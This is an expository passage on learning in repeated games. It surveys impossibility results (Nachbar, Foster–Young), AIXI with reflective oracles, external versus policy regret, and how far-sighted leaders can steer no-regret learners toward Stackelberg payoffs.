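
### Nachbar's theorem and the evil twin

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that the problem does not come from choosing too small a class. The theorem concerns an infinitely repeated game with discounting between two players, neither of whom has a weakly dominant action (one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does). It also assumes that the class of policies each player considers possible is *neutral*, which roughly means that the class does not depend on the payoffs or favour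 one player or action. For each policy in the class, the class must also contain the same policy with the actions relabelled and, if the policy randomises, a deterministic policy that only takes actions the original might have taken.

If the players are impatient enough, at least one of them either has a prior that would not let the player learn to predict every policy in the opponent's class, or has no best response to that prior within the player's own class. In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and some other games, this is true however patient the players are.

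*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) gives the version of the proof that is easiest to follow, which uses an "evil twin". Any deterministic policy for the matcher has an evil twin, which runs the same policy to work out what she will do and then plays the other side of the coin. Since the twin is a relabelled copy of her policy, neutrality implies that it is in the class she considers possible. If she can learn to predict every policy in that class, she would learn to predict the twin, and would then see that her own policy was going to lose every round. Her policy therefore can't be a best response. Randomising doesn't help, because a randomising policy is a best response only if the deterministic policies it mixes are best responses too, and each of those has an evil twin.

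Suppose each player considers every policy its opponent might use that remembers at most ten rounds. Each will want to use a policy outside that class to exploit what it learns. Allowing a hundred rounds, or every policy a computer program could carry out, only makes the best response more complicated, so each player is in effect certain that it is more sophisticated than its opponent.

Nachbar does not claim that learning must fail. If each player is certain from the start that the other is tossing a fair coin, both can toss coins and be right, but their beliefs are then already in equilibrium before they learn anything. The theorem also does not always apply to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because defection is dominant in each round.

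### Almost nobody is exactly indifferent

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved an impossibility result that holds for all priors and for any way of learning from observed moves. It therefore does not depend on neutrality, a restriction on beliefs that a cleverly chosen prior might avoid. The players do not know each other's payoffs exactly. In one example, a man and a woman play matching pennies for prizes. If both coins show heads, he buys her an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, he buys her a milkshake. If the coins differ, she buys him a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes the prizes.

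Suppose first that each player cares only about today's round. If each were certain to play a particular side and the other predicted it, one of them would want to switch. So for both to predict well, at least one must be randomising, and a strictly rational player randomises only when exactly indifferent. Suppose the record so far leads one player to expect heads from the other with probability 0.127. He is indifferent only if his four utilities satisfy one exact equation. Only finitely many records are possible after any given number of rounds, so there are only finitely many such equations. If his utilities were drawn at random from a continuous range before the game began, the probability that they satisfy any of these equations is zero.

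Players who care about the future are harder to analyse because they might use complicated conditional policies. Foster and Young show that accurate prediction would still force both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again can happen only for a set of payoffs with probability zero. The full theorem applies when small random amounts are added to the payoffs of any two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the actions. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium.

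This proof depends heavily on perfect maximisation. A player willing to lose a thousandth of a penny could randomise when nearly indifferent, and the argument about exact equations would no longer apply. The failure also may not show up in average play. In *fictitious play*, each player best-responds to the frequencies of the other's past moves. In matching pennies those frequencies approach 50:50, as they would in equilibrium, though typically neither player ever randomises. Nachbar adds that in some larger games fictitious play cycles in ways that an outsider can easily see but the players miss.

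### AIXI and the reflective oracle

Computer scientists face the same difficulty when they define an ideal learner. Marcus Hutter's *AIXI* is an agent that considers every computable environment and favors simpler ones, halving an environment's prior weight for each extra bit in the shortest program for it. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes's rule and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can do this exactly, because it would have to deal correctly with programs that run forever without producing an answer. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore not computable, so neither AIXI has the other among its hypotheses. Adding AIXI to the hypotheses does not help, because an agent that considers the larger set is more powerful than AIXI and is not itself in that set.

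Leike and colleagues solved this with a *reflective oracle*, an idea that Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. Given a program, an input and a number p, this one must answer yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the two are equal, it may answer either way or at random. The program may itself consult the oracle, even about its own output.

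The oracle avoids paradox by randomising with the right odds, as the fugitive does to avoid being predictable. A program might ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. If the oracle said yes 60% of the time, the program would output 1 only 40% of the time, and the rule would then require the oracle always to say no. But if the oracle says yes exactly half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability one half, and at that probability the rule allows the oracle to answer at random.

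Now take the class of all policies and environments that programs can compute with the oracle's help. Leike and colleagues prove that a Bayesian mixture of the environments in this class also belongs to the class, and so does a best policy for each environment. To choose between left and right, with values between 0 and 1, an agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of left − value of right + 1) / 2

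and asks the oracle whether this is more than one half. If left is worth 0.7 and right 0.5, the probability is 0.6, the oracle says yes, and the agent goes left. If the two are equally good, the oracle may pick at random. Each agent's best policy is therefore in the class that the others consider, even though it depends on forecasts of agents that are forecasting it.

The construction avoids Nachbar's result because the class is not neutral. A deterministic best policy always exists, but programs with the oracle typically can't compute it, so the class can contain a randomising policy without the deterministic versions that neutrality requires. An evil twin can send the oracle the same query as its victim, but in a tie the oracle draws a separate random answer for the twin. The construction is also compatible with Foster and Young's theorem, because a payoff drawn at random from a continuous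 range is almost never a computable number.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, write that the 2016 paper did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers. The earlier work concentrated on agents that do not know what game they are playing. The new paper proves that ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game, with beliefs over the oracle class, converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium. This includes equilibria in which the players must randomise, although Bayesian decision theory does not require them to. The paper also extends the method to agents that predict their own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops this extension into a theory of agents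 that reason alike.

### Unknown games

An agent that has to learn both the game and how its opponent plays may never find out what it needs to know, even if its prior contains a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and her opponent always plays heads. She wins two-thirds of the rounds and he wins one-third, though either could win every round by adjusting to the other. Neither tries, because each has a *dogmatic prior*, a belief that any departure from the current routine will very probably mean never receiving anything again. Given this belief, not experimenting is rational, so neither player sees evidence that the belief is wrong.

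*Thompson sampling* explores more. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents do this over the oracle class, then for any ε the probability that each is within ε of a best response approaches 1. But this standard compares an agent only with the best it could still do from its current position, so an agent meets it even if an irreversible mistake while exploring has left it unable to earn anything under any policy.

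Convergence also does not ensure a good outcome for the players. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, notes that two Thompson samplers may not end up cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since constant defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance, as it did for the players whose trust in the grudger differed by one percentage point.

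No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but a program can approximate it. The program builds larger and larger tables of the oracle's answers, checks each for consistency, and backtracks when it finds a contradiction. The answers eventually settle, but nobody can tell at any point how close they are to their final values. Leike and colleagues describe their results as purely theoretical.

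Nachbar considers players that are ordinary programs. Such a player has a computable prior and can compute a policy close to the best response to it. But no computable prior can give weight to every policy that a program could follow, so the player's prior may leave out the opponent's policy.

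## Measuring regret when the opponent reacts

A learner doesn't need a suitable prior if it doesn't forecast its opponent. Many learning algorithms instead try to limit *regret*, the gap between what the learner earned and what some simple alternative would have earned. One of them, *multiplicative weights*, gives each action a weight, raises the weights of actions that would have done well in the last round, and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. Over T rounds, its regret grows only about as fast as the square root of T, even if an adversary chooses the payoffs. When the opponent reacts, the designer must choose how to calculate what the alternative would have earned. Using the opponent's actual moves treats the world as fixed, while using the moves the opponent would have made in response to the alternative treats it as responsive.

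### Two counterfactuals

Suppose the learner plays the actions a₁, a₂ and so on up to round T. Its payoff in round t, uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ), may depend on everything it has done so far, because the opponent may have been watching. *External regret* compares the learner with the best single action a, holding the opponent's moves as they were:

External regret = maxₐ Σₜ [uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, aₜ)]

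*Policy regret* compares it with having played a from the first round on, with the opponent reacting to that instead:

Policy regret = maxₐ Σₜ [uₜ(a, …, a, a) − uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, aₜ)]

If the learner randomises, both formulas use expected payoffs. A *no-regret learner* is one whose average external regret per round goes to zero.

An opponent is *oblivious* if the payoffs in each round depend only on the learner's current action, as if the opponent had fixed all its moves in advance. It is *adaptive* if it may react to earlier actions. Against an oblivious opponent, the two formulas give the same number. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced the term policy regret and pointed out that external regret describes an impossible situation when the opponent adapts, because it assumes the opponent reacts to the learner's real moves while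 the learner plays something else. A learner can even reduce its external regret by making the alternatives worse. Suppose one action always causes the opponent to make the next round worthless whatever the learner does. Repeating that action leaves almost no external regret, since no other action would have earned more in those rounds.

### A hundred rounds against tit-for-tat

Three ways of playing 100 rounds of the standard dilemma against tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies, compare as follows:

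| Learner's play | Total earned | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Alternate, cooperating first | 253 | 51 | 47 |

The steady cooperator earns 300 against 100 cooperative moves. Defecting against those same moves would have earned 500, so its external regret is 200, or 2 a round, even though its partner would have stopped cooperating after the first defection. The steady defector's partner cooperates once and then defects 99 times. Defecting is the best reply to every one of those moves, so the defector's external regret is zero. Policy regret compares each player's earnings with the 300 that steady cooperation earns when the partner reacts, so the cooperator's regret is zero and the defector's is higher.

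In the standard prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns at least 1 more per round than cooperating, whatever the opponent does in that round. A player's external regret is therefore at least the number of rounds in which it cooperated, so the share of rounds in which a no-regret learner cooperates must approach zero. Training an agent to have no external regret thus means training it to defect almost always, whether the opponent is a grudger, a copier or another learner.

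### Opponents with long and short memories

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent. Suppose a learner has two actions, A and B, and is at least as likely to play A first as B. An opponent could give the maximum reward in every round if the learner starts with B, but no reward after round 1 if it starts with A. The learner starts with A at least half the time, so on average it loses at least about half of the reward it could have earned. Its external regret is still zero, because all actions give the same reward after round 1. Experience can't help the learner, because only its first action affects its later rewards.

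A simple remedy works if the opponent remembers only the learner's last m actions. The learner picks an action, repeats it for a block of more than m rounds, and passes only the block's average payoff to its learning algorithm, as if the whole block had been one round. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent reacts only to the current action. Against tit-for-tat with blocks of 100 rounds, a block of cooperation averages 2.97 or 3 and a block of defection averages 1 or 1.04, depending on the previous block. The algorithm therefore learns to cooperate when it receives block averages, even though it learns to defect when it receives the payoff from each round.

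The drawback is slower learning. For a learner that sees only its own payoffs, the guaranteed limit on regret over T rounds grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. Over a million rounds, that is about 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

### No regret of one kind means regret of the other

A learner with no policy regret can still have external regret, even though policy regret looks like the stricter standard. The table suggests this, and Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that avoiding one kind of regret can rule out avoiding the other. In a simple case of their example, the learner has two actions, A and B. If its last two actions were both A, then A has a payoff of one half and B has a payoff of 1. After any other pair of actions, both have a payoff of 0.

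Always playing A earns 1/2 per round, the most any constant action can earn, so it has no policy regret. But B would have earned 1 in each of those rounds, so the external regret is 1/2 per round. Repeating the cycle A, A, B earns 1 every third round, or 1/3 per round. This has no external regret, because the learner takes the better action whenever either action would earn anything, but its policy regret is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 per round.

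No sequence of actions brings both external regret and policy regret to zero. Let x be the share of rounds in which the learner plays A after two earlier As. Its external regret is x/2 a round. Each payoff of 1 takes three rounds, two to prepare and one to collect, so policy regret is at least (1 − x)/6 a round. If external regret is zero, policy regret is therefore at least 1/6 a round, and if policy regret is zero, external regret is 1/2 a round.

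### Why stability matters so much

The payoffs in that example come from a mechanism that has no payoff of its own to pursue. Arora and colleagues argue that real opponents more often do pursue their own payoffs, and they prove that the conflict disappears if both players use no-regret algorithms that are *stable*. An algorithm is stable if changing the last m moves in its input would change its probabilities so little that the changes, summed over T rounds, grow more slowly than T. Multiplicative weights is stable with a suitable step size, because changing the last m moves shifts its probabilities by at most about m/√T in any round. That bound is one hundredth when m is 10 and T is a million.

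The proof splits a player's policy regret into the external regret and whatever more the alternative action would have earned because the opponent reacted to it. The theorem holds because a stable opponent barely reacts within m rounds, which keeps the second part small and makes the opponent nearly oblivious over that span. Tit-for-tat is as unstable as an opponent can be, since changing one of the player's moves reverses its next move.

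The 2018 paper also extends policy regret to opponents with longer memories, by changing only the learner's last m actions at each point and keeping the earlier ones fixed. This can miss long-run gains against multiplicative weights, which bases its choices on every past round. Suppose two such learners have settled on hare in the stag hunt and earn 1 a round. If one of them had hunted stag for only the last ten rounds, the other would hardly have changed its behaviour, so with m = 10 neither has any regret. If it had hunted stag from the beginning, the other would have learned that stag pays 2, and both would have earned nearly 2 a round for most of the game. A player who plans over the longer span can exploit how slowly the other learner adapts.

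When no-regret learners play each other, their average play approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. In these, as in a correlated equilibrium, a chance device suggests an action to each player, but players must decide whether to obey before hearing the suggestion, and their only alternative is to play one fixed action throughout. Arora and colleagues define a *policy equilibrium* for learners without policy regret. In this equilibrium, the device gives each player a rule for responding to the other's recent moves, and neither player could gain by switching to a fixed action, given how the other player would respond to the switch under their rule.

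Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout satisfy this definition, since each earns 3 and constant defection would bring 1. Mutual cooperation is not a coarse correlated equilibrium of the dilemma, because that concept holds the opponent's play fixed, so a defector would keep earning 5. The definition does not select cooperation, however, because every coarse correlated equilibrium corresponds to a policy equilibrium, so mutual defection also qualifies.

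### Partners that no algorithm can learn

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, study a learner, Alice, who has to work with an unknown but cooperative partner, Bob. They compare her long-run average payoff with what she would have averaged by playing the best fixed action from the start.

The first obstacle to measuring regret is that an opponent may hold a grudge. In one example game, Alice chooses between actions A and B. Bob can try to match her choice, which is worth 2 if they match and 0 if they don't, or play a safe action that is always worth 1. One possible Bob plays the match for A until Alice plays B, and then plays safe forever. Another plays the match for B until she plays A, and then does the same. Alice must make her first move before she can find out which Bob she faces, and the wrong move can't be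 undone. The best she can guarantee is an average of 1.5, by tossing a coin to choose that move.

Loftin and Oliehoek then rule out grudges by considering only *open-ended* partners. If Alice sticks to one action with such a partner, her long-run average payoff doesn't depend on what she did before. Fictitious play is open-ended when the two players share a payoff, but it can adapt very slowly. If Alice has played one action for a thousand rounds, she may have to play the other for more than a thousand before Bob, using fictitious play, follows. Earlier guarantees for learners had assumed that this wait was fixed or grew only slowly.

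Even with a forgiving partner, no algorithm always succeeds. Suppose Alice earns 1 if she and Bob choose the same one of N actions, and 0 otherwise. If her algorithm eventually settles on an action, Bob can play at random until she has almost certainly settled, then match only one action, chosen because she was unlikely to settle on it. If her algorithm never stops exploring, Bob can predict how long she will stay with each action and start matching her only after that. She then earns about 1/N a round, although any action would have earned her 1 a round if she had kept to it. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that for any algorithm, including those that leave it to chance whether they settle, some open-ended strategy for Bob gives Alice a regret of at least about ½((N − 2)/N)² a round. This bound is 0.06 with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches one half as N grows.

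The theorem requires Bob to know Alice's algorithm, and if that algorithm leaves settling to chance, his strategy may not be computable. Loftin and Oliehoek left open whether some computable algorithm could succeed against every computable open-ended partner. Bob's behaviour also makes no sense for someone who shares Alice's goal, since he could just repeat one action and let her find it.

Loftin and Oliehoek therefore suggest assuming that Bob adapts rationally. In one version, his strategy must be the simplest best response to his beliefs about Alice. If he is sure that Alice will always play her first action, he has no reason to hold a grudge, because always matching that action is simpler and earns the same. In another version, players at the lowest level never adapt, those at the next level adapt to players who don't, and so on up to some maximum level. The proposal is close to Harsanyi's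 reply to Kadane and Larkey, that the other player's rationality is information, and a learner who ignores it has to prepare for partners it is unlikely to meet. Loftin and Oliehoek did not have learning algorithms with guarantees under either version.

### Repeated policy regret

Policy regret as defined so far compares the learner only with fixed actions, so tit-for-tat itself is never among the alternatives. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, compare whole policies. If J(π, σ) is the learner's total expected payoff when it follows π and the opponents follow σ, then

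Repeated policy regret = max J(π′, σ) − J(π, σ)

where π′ ranges over a set of permitted alternatives. An alternative may respond to the history and change over time, and the opponents respond to it from the first round on. Liu and colleagues also object that the 2018 stability condition makes opponents insensitive to recent play, which leaves out much of what makes an opponent adaptive.

The main example is the standard prisoner's dilemma with all payoffs divided by 5. Two no-regret learners end up defecting and earn 0.2 each a round. Two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each, although each has external regret of 0.4 a round. Their repeated policy regret is at most 0.4 in total, however long the game lasts, because the only profitable change is to defect in the final round. Two players who always defect have no repeated policy regret, because neither can do better against a partner who will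 defect anyway, so low regret on the new measure is compatible with cooperation but does not require it.

The alternatives that a learner is compared with must be limited in how quickly they change and how much they remember. In one game, the opponent always shows the side of a coin that the learner is less likely to guess. The learner is wrong at least half the time, while an alternative that could change its guess freely from round to round would always be right. The alternatives must therefore change slowly. Their memory must also be imperfect, because a single unchanging rule could make the same perfect guesses by counting the rounds.

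The opponent's memory must also be limited. Liu and colleagues add two special opening moves for the opponent to the dilemma. After one, the opponent copies the learner's first action forever, and after the other, it plays the opposite action forever. The opponent opens with whichever move will make it defect forever if the learner takes its more likely first action, although the other action would have made it cooperate forever. This opponent never looks back more than one round, because its own last move stores the information it needs.

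Since a short memory is not enough, Liu and colleagues require the opponent's memory to fade. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the opponent's probability of taking any given action after one may be at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)) times its probability after the other, where γ is below 1. This excludes strict tit-for-tat, whose probability of cooperating jumps between 0 and 1. A tit-for-tat player who sometimes makes mistakes can meet the condition if γ is close to 1. But the guarantee for one of their algorithms requires γ to be at most 1/8 with two players. In a game with two actions, the history could then change the opponent's probability of cooperating by at most 1/15, or about 7 percentage points, so this guarantee covers opponents who react only slightly.

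Minimising the new regret is also hard to compute, because the learner's payoff depends on products of its own probabilities in successive rounds, and step-by-step improvement can get stuck. Liu and colleagues offer three algorithms:

- The first relies on an oracle that solves this kind of optimisation problem, which may be infeasible in practice.
- The second minimises a *local* regret, which counts only the effect of changing the policy in one round while leaving it alone in the others. This makes the problem linear, so small steps in the direction of improvement work. It is the algorithm that needs γ to be at most 1/8.
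- The third treats the last few rounds as the state of the game and chooses how often each combination of recent history and moves should occur. Average payoff is linear in these frequencies. The learner cannot set the opponents' part of them, however, so the method works only if the opponents change their policies slowly.

They tested the local version on a stag hunt in which two stag hunters get 1 each and two hare hunters get 0.5 each. If the players choose differently, the hare hunter gets 0.8 and the stag hunter gets 0.1. Stag is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than two-thirds likely to choose it, so random starting points favour hare. They had both players minimise local regret for 100,000 steps, with memories of one, two or three rounds, and averaged the results over 10,000 random starts. They report that the players reached the stag equilibrium more often. They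 suggest this is because the new measure may allow more equilibria, but that does not explain why learners would find the better ones, and the paper leaves proofs about which equilibrium emerges to future work.

### Games with a changing state

In a *Markov game*, the players' actions also change a state, such as positions on a road or the balance of an account, and the learner plays many episodes of several steps each. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) shows that an opponent's short memory is not enough to make learning feasible. If the opponent's way of responding can change arbitrarily between episodes, the number of episodes needed to learn can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. If the opponent follows a fixed but arbitrary rule, the learner may have to try nearly every policy separately. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10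 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. Learning becomes feasible when the opponent also responds similarly to similar policies, because trying one policy gives the learner information about many others.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends this to learners that see only partial signals of the state. Arora assumes that the opponent responds to the learner's last m policies according to a fixed rule, and that its responses vary smoothly with those policies. The algorithm keeps all the models that fit its data reasonably well and adopts the policy that would earn the most under the most favourable of them. After each switch of policy, it discards the data from the first few episodes, while the opponent adjusts. It switches again early if new data contradict the model. Over T episodes, its policy regret grows as √T, apart from logarithmic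 factors. Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on √T, even if the opponent never reacts and the learner can see the state. Under these assumptions, the opponent's reactions do not change how regret grows with the number of episodes.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that when the opponent best-responds to each of the learner's policies, the benchmark in policy regret is the *Stackelberg value*, the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy first and having the other player best-respond to it. In the long run, a learner with no policy regret against such an opponent earns as much on average as a player who knew all the opponent's responses from the start.

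## How a far-sighted player can steer a learner

In the output game, two firms that each take the other's output as fixed end up producing 4 and earning 16 each. A firm that can foresee how its rival will respond does better. If it produces x, the rival's best response is 6 − x/2. The price is then also 6 − x/2, so the firm earns x(6 − x/2), which is largest at x = 6. The rival then produces 3 and earns 9, while the firm earns 18.

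The leading firm's best response to an output of 3 is 4.5, not 6. Cutting its output to 4.5 would earn it 20.25 in a single round, but its rival would see the cut and expand. To keep the lead, the firm must forgo that gain in every round and also earn less at the start. Suppose both firms have been producing 4 and the rival always best-responds to the previous round. When the leader first moves to 6, the price drops to 2 and the leader earns 12 instead of 16. It earns 18 in every later round, so from the fourth round on, its total profit exceeds what it would have earned by staying at 4.

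If both firms try to lead, they produce 12 in total, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. A firm that is certain its rival will stay at 6 does best to produce 3 and earn 9. A firm therefore profits from foresight only when its rival lacks it, or at least gives way.

### The Stackelberg value

In the output game, each firm earns 18 by committing first while the other best-responds. This is its Stackelberg value, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. By convention, a follower who is indifferent between two responses picks the one the leader prefers. The value is never below what the leader would earn in a Nash equilibrium, because the leader could always commit to its equilibrium strategy.

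The leader may also commit to a randomised strategy, which can be worth far more than committing to a single action. Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, tested learning algorithms on a game that shows this. Without one action that is never worth playing, its payoffs are:

| | Second player plays A | Second player plays B |
|---|---|---|
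| First player plays Up | 6, 10 | 10, 7 |
| First player plays Down | 5, 30 | 15, 15 |

A is better than B for the second player whatever the first player does, and Up is the best response to A, so the equilibrium gives the second player 10. If the second player commits to B, the first player goes Down and the second player earns 15. The second player can do better still by committing to a mix of A and B, because the first player prefers Down as long as the second player plays A less than five-sixths of the time. Playing A just under that often earns the second player almost 27.5. The first player also gains slightly, earning about 6.7 instead of 6, unlike the follower in the output game, who loses 7.

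A computer can calculate a Stackelberg value by solving one linear program for each of the follower's actions. Each program considers the leader's mixed strategies against which that action is a best response, and finds the one that gives the leader the highest payoff. The Stackelberg value is the largest of these payoffs. The calculation is fast even for large games, but it requires both players' payoffs.

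In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the Stackelberg value is only 1 because defection is dominant. A player known to copy the other player's move can get 3, but copying is a rule for reacting, and the Stackelberg value is defined only for single-round strategies.

### Leading a no-regret learner

A leader in a repeated game doesn't need to announce its strategy if the other player is learning from experience. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proved that a leader who knows the game can average nearly the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. The leader plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best. This works as long as no mixture of the learner's other actions is at least as good for the learner as that response, whatever the leader plays.

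In the game above, the second player could lead by playing A 80% of the time throughout. Down then earns the learner 0.2 more per round than Up on average, so every round of Up adds 0.2 to the learner's expected external regret. A learner that avoids external regret therefore has to play Down in almost every round. If its algorithm keeps its regret below 1,000 over a million rounds, for example, it can play Up in at most 5,000 of them. In all the others, the leader earns 27 on average.

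In constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the leader can't average more than the equilibrium payoff against a no-regret learner, because the learner secures its own equilibrium payoff on average. If a pursuer chose among the three bridges with a no-regret algorithm, a long series of fugitives could not average a survival rate noticeably above 59.5%, however well they planned.

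The learner's algorithm can also limit what the leader earns. *Swap regret* measures how much more the learner would have earned by replacing each action with another in all the rounds where it played that action, with the opponent's moves held fixed, as in external regret. A *no-swap-regret learner* is one whose average swap regret per round goes to zero. Deng and colleagues prove that no leader can average more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner. If the learner played an action b that was not a best response to the average of the leader's moves in those rounds, it would have swap regret. So b is a best response to that average mixture, apart from a vanishing share of rounds, and the leader could have earned the same by committing to the mixture. By definition, this can't exceed the Stackelberg value.

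A learner with only two actions, A and B, has this protection if it has no external regret. Replacing every A with B, and leaving the Bs alone, gives the same result as playing B throughout, which external regret already covers. The same holds for replacing every B with A, and the gain from swapping the two actions is the sum of those two gains.

### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

With three actions, a learner can have no external regret and still do badly against a leader who changes its play over time. Deng and colleagues show this for *mean-based* learners, which almost never play an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Precisely, over T rounds, if one action's total is more than γT below another's, the learner plays the lower one with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. Multiplicative weights and several other standard algorithms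 are mean-based.

In their example, the leader chooses a row and the learner a column. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The 0.01 stands for a small number, set to √γ. The leader would like to play Bottom against Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the leader loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives the leader more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

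Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds, and the leader plays Top for the first 5,000 and Bottom for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the learner always choose the column with the highest total so far, starting with Left.

| Rounds | Leader plays | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Learner plays | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5,000 | Top | 0 to 50 | 0 to −5,000 | 0 | Left | 0 |
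| 5,001 to 5,050 | Bottom | 50 to 0 | −5,000 to −4,950 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 5,051 to 10,000 | Bottom | 0 to −4,950 | −4,950 to 0 | 0 | Right | 9,900 |

The leader earns nothing in the first half, but Mid's record from those rounds is so bad that the learner avoids it for the whole second half, even though Mid is then the best response in every round. The leader averages 0.99 a round. A learner using multiplicative weights would switch less sharply, but over a long game the leader would still average nearly 1.

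The learner earns 0 in total. The best fixed column would also have earned 0, so the learner has no external regret. Its swap regret is 4,950, because Mid would have earned 1 in each round the learner played Right. A no-swap-regret learner would have moved to Mid early in the second half, and the leader would then have lost 2 a round.

The leader has to know when the game will end. After round 10,000, Mid is about to overtake Right, and Left regains only 0.01 for each round of Top. Meanwhile, the leader loses 2 a round as long as the learner stays with Right. The leader can then do little better than alternate between the rows and break even, so in a much longer game the early profit would add almost nothing to the leader's average payoff per round.

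Deng and colleagues describe the general task as a control problem. The totals for the learner's N actions are the coordinates of a point, and the space divides into N regions according to which total is highest. Each move by the leader pushes the point in a known direction, and the point's region determines what the learner plays. The leader wants the most profitable path. Only the gaps between totals matter, and the order of moves within a region makes no difference, so the leader needs to choose only where the path crosses from one region to the next. They conjectured that the best plan needs at most N steps, perhaps repeated, but did not find a way to compute it.

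### Whether to adopt a learning rule

If learners can be steered, a self-interested agent has to consider whether to be one. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) study a long repeated game in which both players choose their algorithms beforehand and use them throughout. They ask when two no-swap-regret algorithms are in equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain much by switching to another algorithm.

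Two such learners end up, on average, in a correlated equilibrium. A player who switches to leading gets its Stackelberg value instead, which is the most it can get. The two algorithms are therefore in equilibrium only if their correlated equilibrium already gives both players their Stackelberg values. Brown and colleagues prove that this almost never happens in games without a *pure* Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. More precisely, after adding small random amounts to all the payoffs of any game, the probability of an exception is zero. Matching pennies and the bridge game are exceptions, because in zero-sum games a leader gets no more than the equilibrium payoff.

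A pure equilibrium doesn't guarantee that learning is stable either. In the output game's pure equilibrium, both firms produce 4 and earn 16, but either could earn 18 by producing 6 in every round while the other learns to produce 3. Neither firm could then gain by changing its algorithm, since 3 is the learner's best reply to a constant 6, though each would prefer the other to be the learner.

A stronger regret guarantee can be a disadvantage. Brown and colleagues found games in which a player facing a no-swap-regret learner never does worse, and may do better, by guaranteeing itself only no external regret instead of no swap regret. The stronger guarantee protects the player against any sequence of opponent moves, but it also rules out some ways of influencing that sequence.

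Bajaj and colleagues use a *rationality ratio* to measure how much an agent can gain by abandoning a prescribed learning algorithm. The ratio is the highest payoff the agent could get by switching to any other algorithm while its opponent keeps to the prescribed one, divided by the agent's payoff when both keep to it. All payoffs must be positive. A ratio of 1 means the agent cannot gain by switching.

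They prove that the ratio has no upper limit for two well-known algorithms, fictitious play and *regret matching*. Regret matching chooses each action with a probability proportional to how much more it would have earned on average than the agent's actual moves. The game with Up and Down shows why the ratio has no limit. When both players use regret matching, they settle on Up and A, which gives the second player 10. In the experiments of Bajaj and colleagues, a second player who always chose B earned 14.9 on average, and one who mixed 15% A with 85% B earned 17.3. The leader calculation gives almost 27.5. If the 30 in the table were 3,000, the two learners would still settle on Up and A, but a leader could earn about 2,500.

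### Learning rules that punish deviation

Bajaj and colleagues bring the ratio down to 1 by adding detection and punishment. In their versions of the two algorithms, the players first try every combination of moves in a fixed order, so that both learn both players' payoffs. Each player then follows the ordinary algorithm and checks whether the other is doing the same. If the other is not, the player switches permanently to the strategy that holds the other's payoff as low as possible.

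Fictitious play is deterministic except when there are ties, so a single wrong move exposes a deviation. Regret matching randomises, so a player must compare the frequency of the other's moves with the probabilities the algorithm prescribes. The player repeats this comparison over longer and longer blocks of rounds, with a narrower tolerance each time, to keep the probability of punishing a player who has not deviated low.

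The method works if a player who deviates earns no more under punishment than it would have by complying. In the example, the first player punishes by always playing Up, which limits the second player to 10, the same as before. If both players comply, they get the same long-run results as with the original algorithm.

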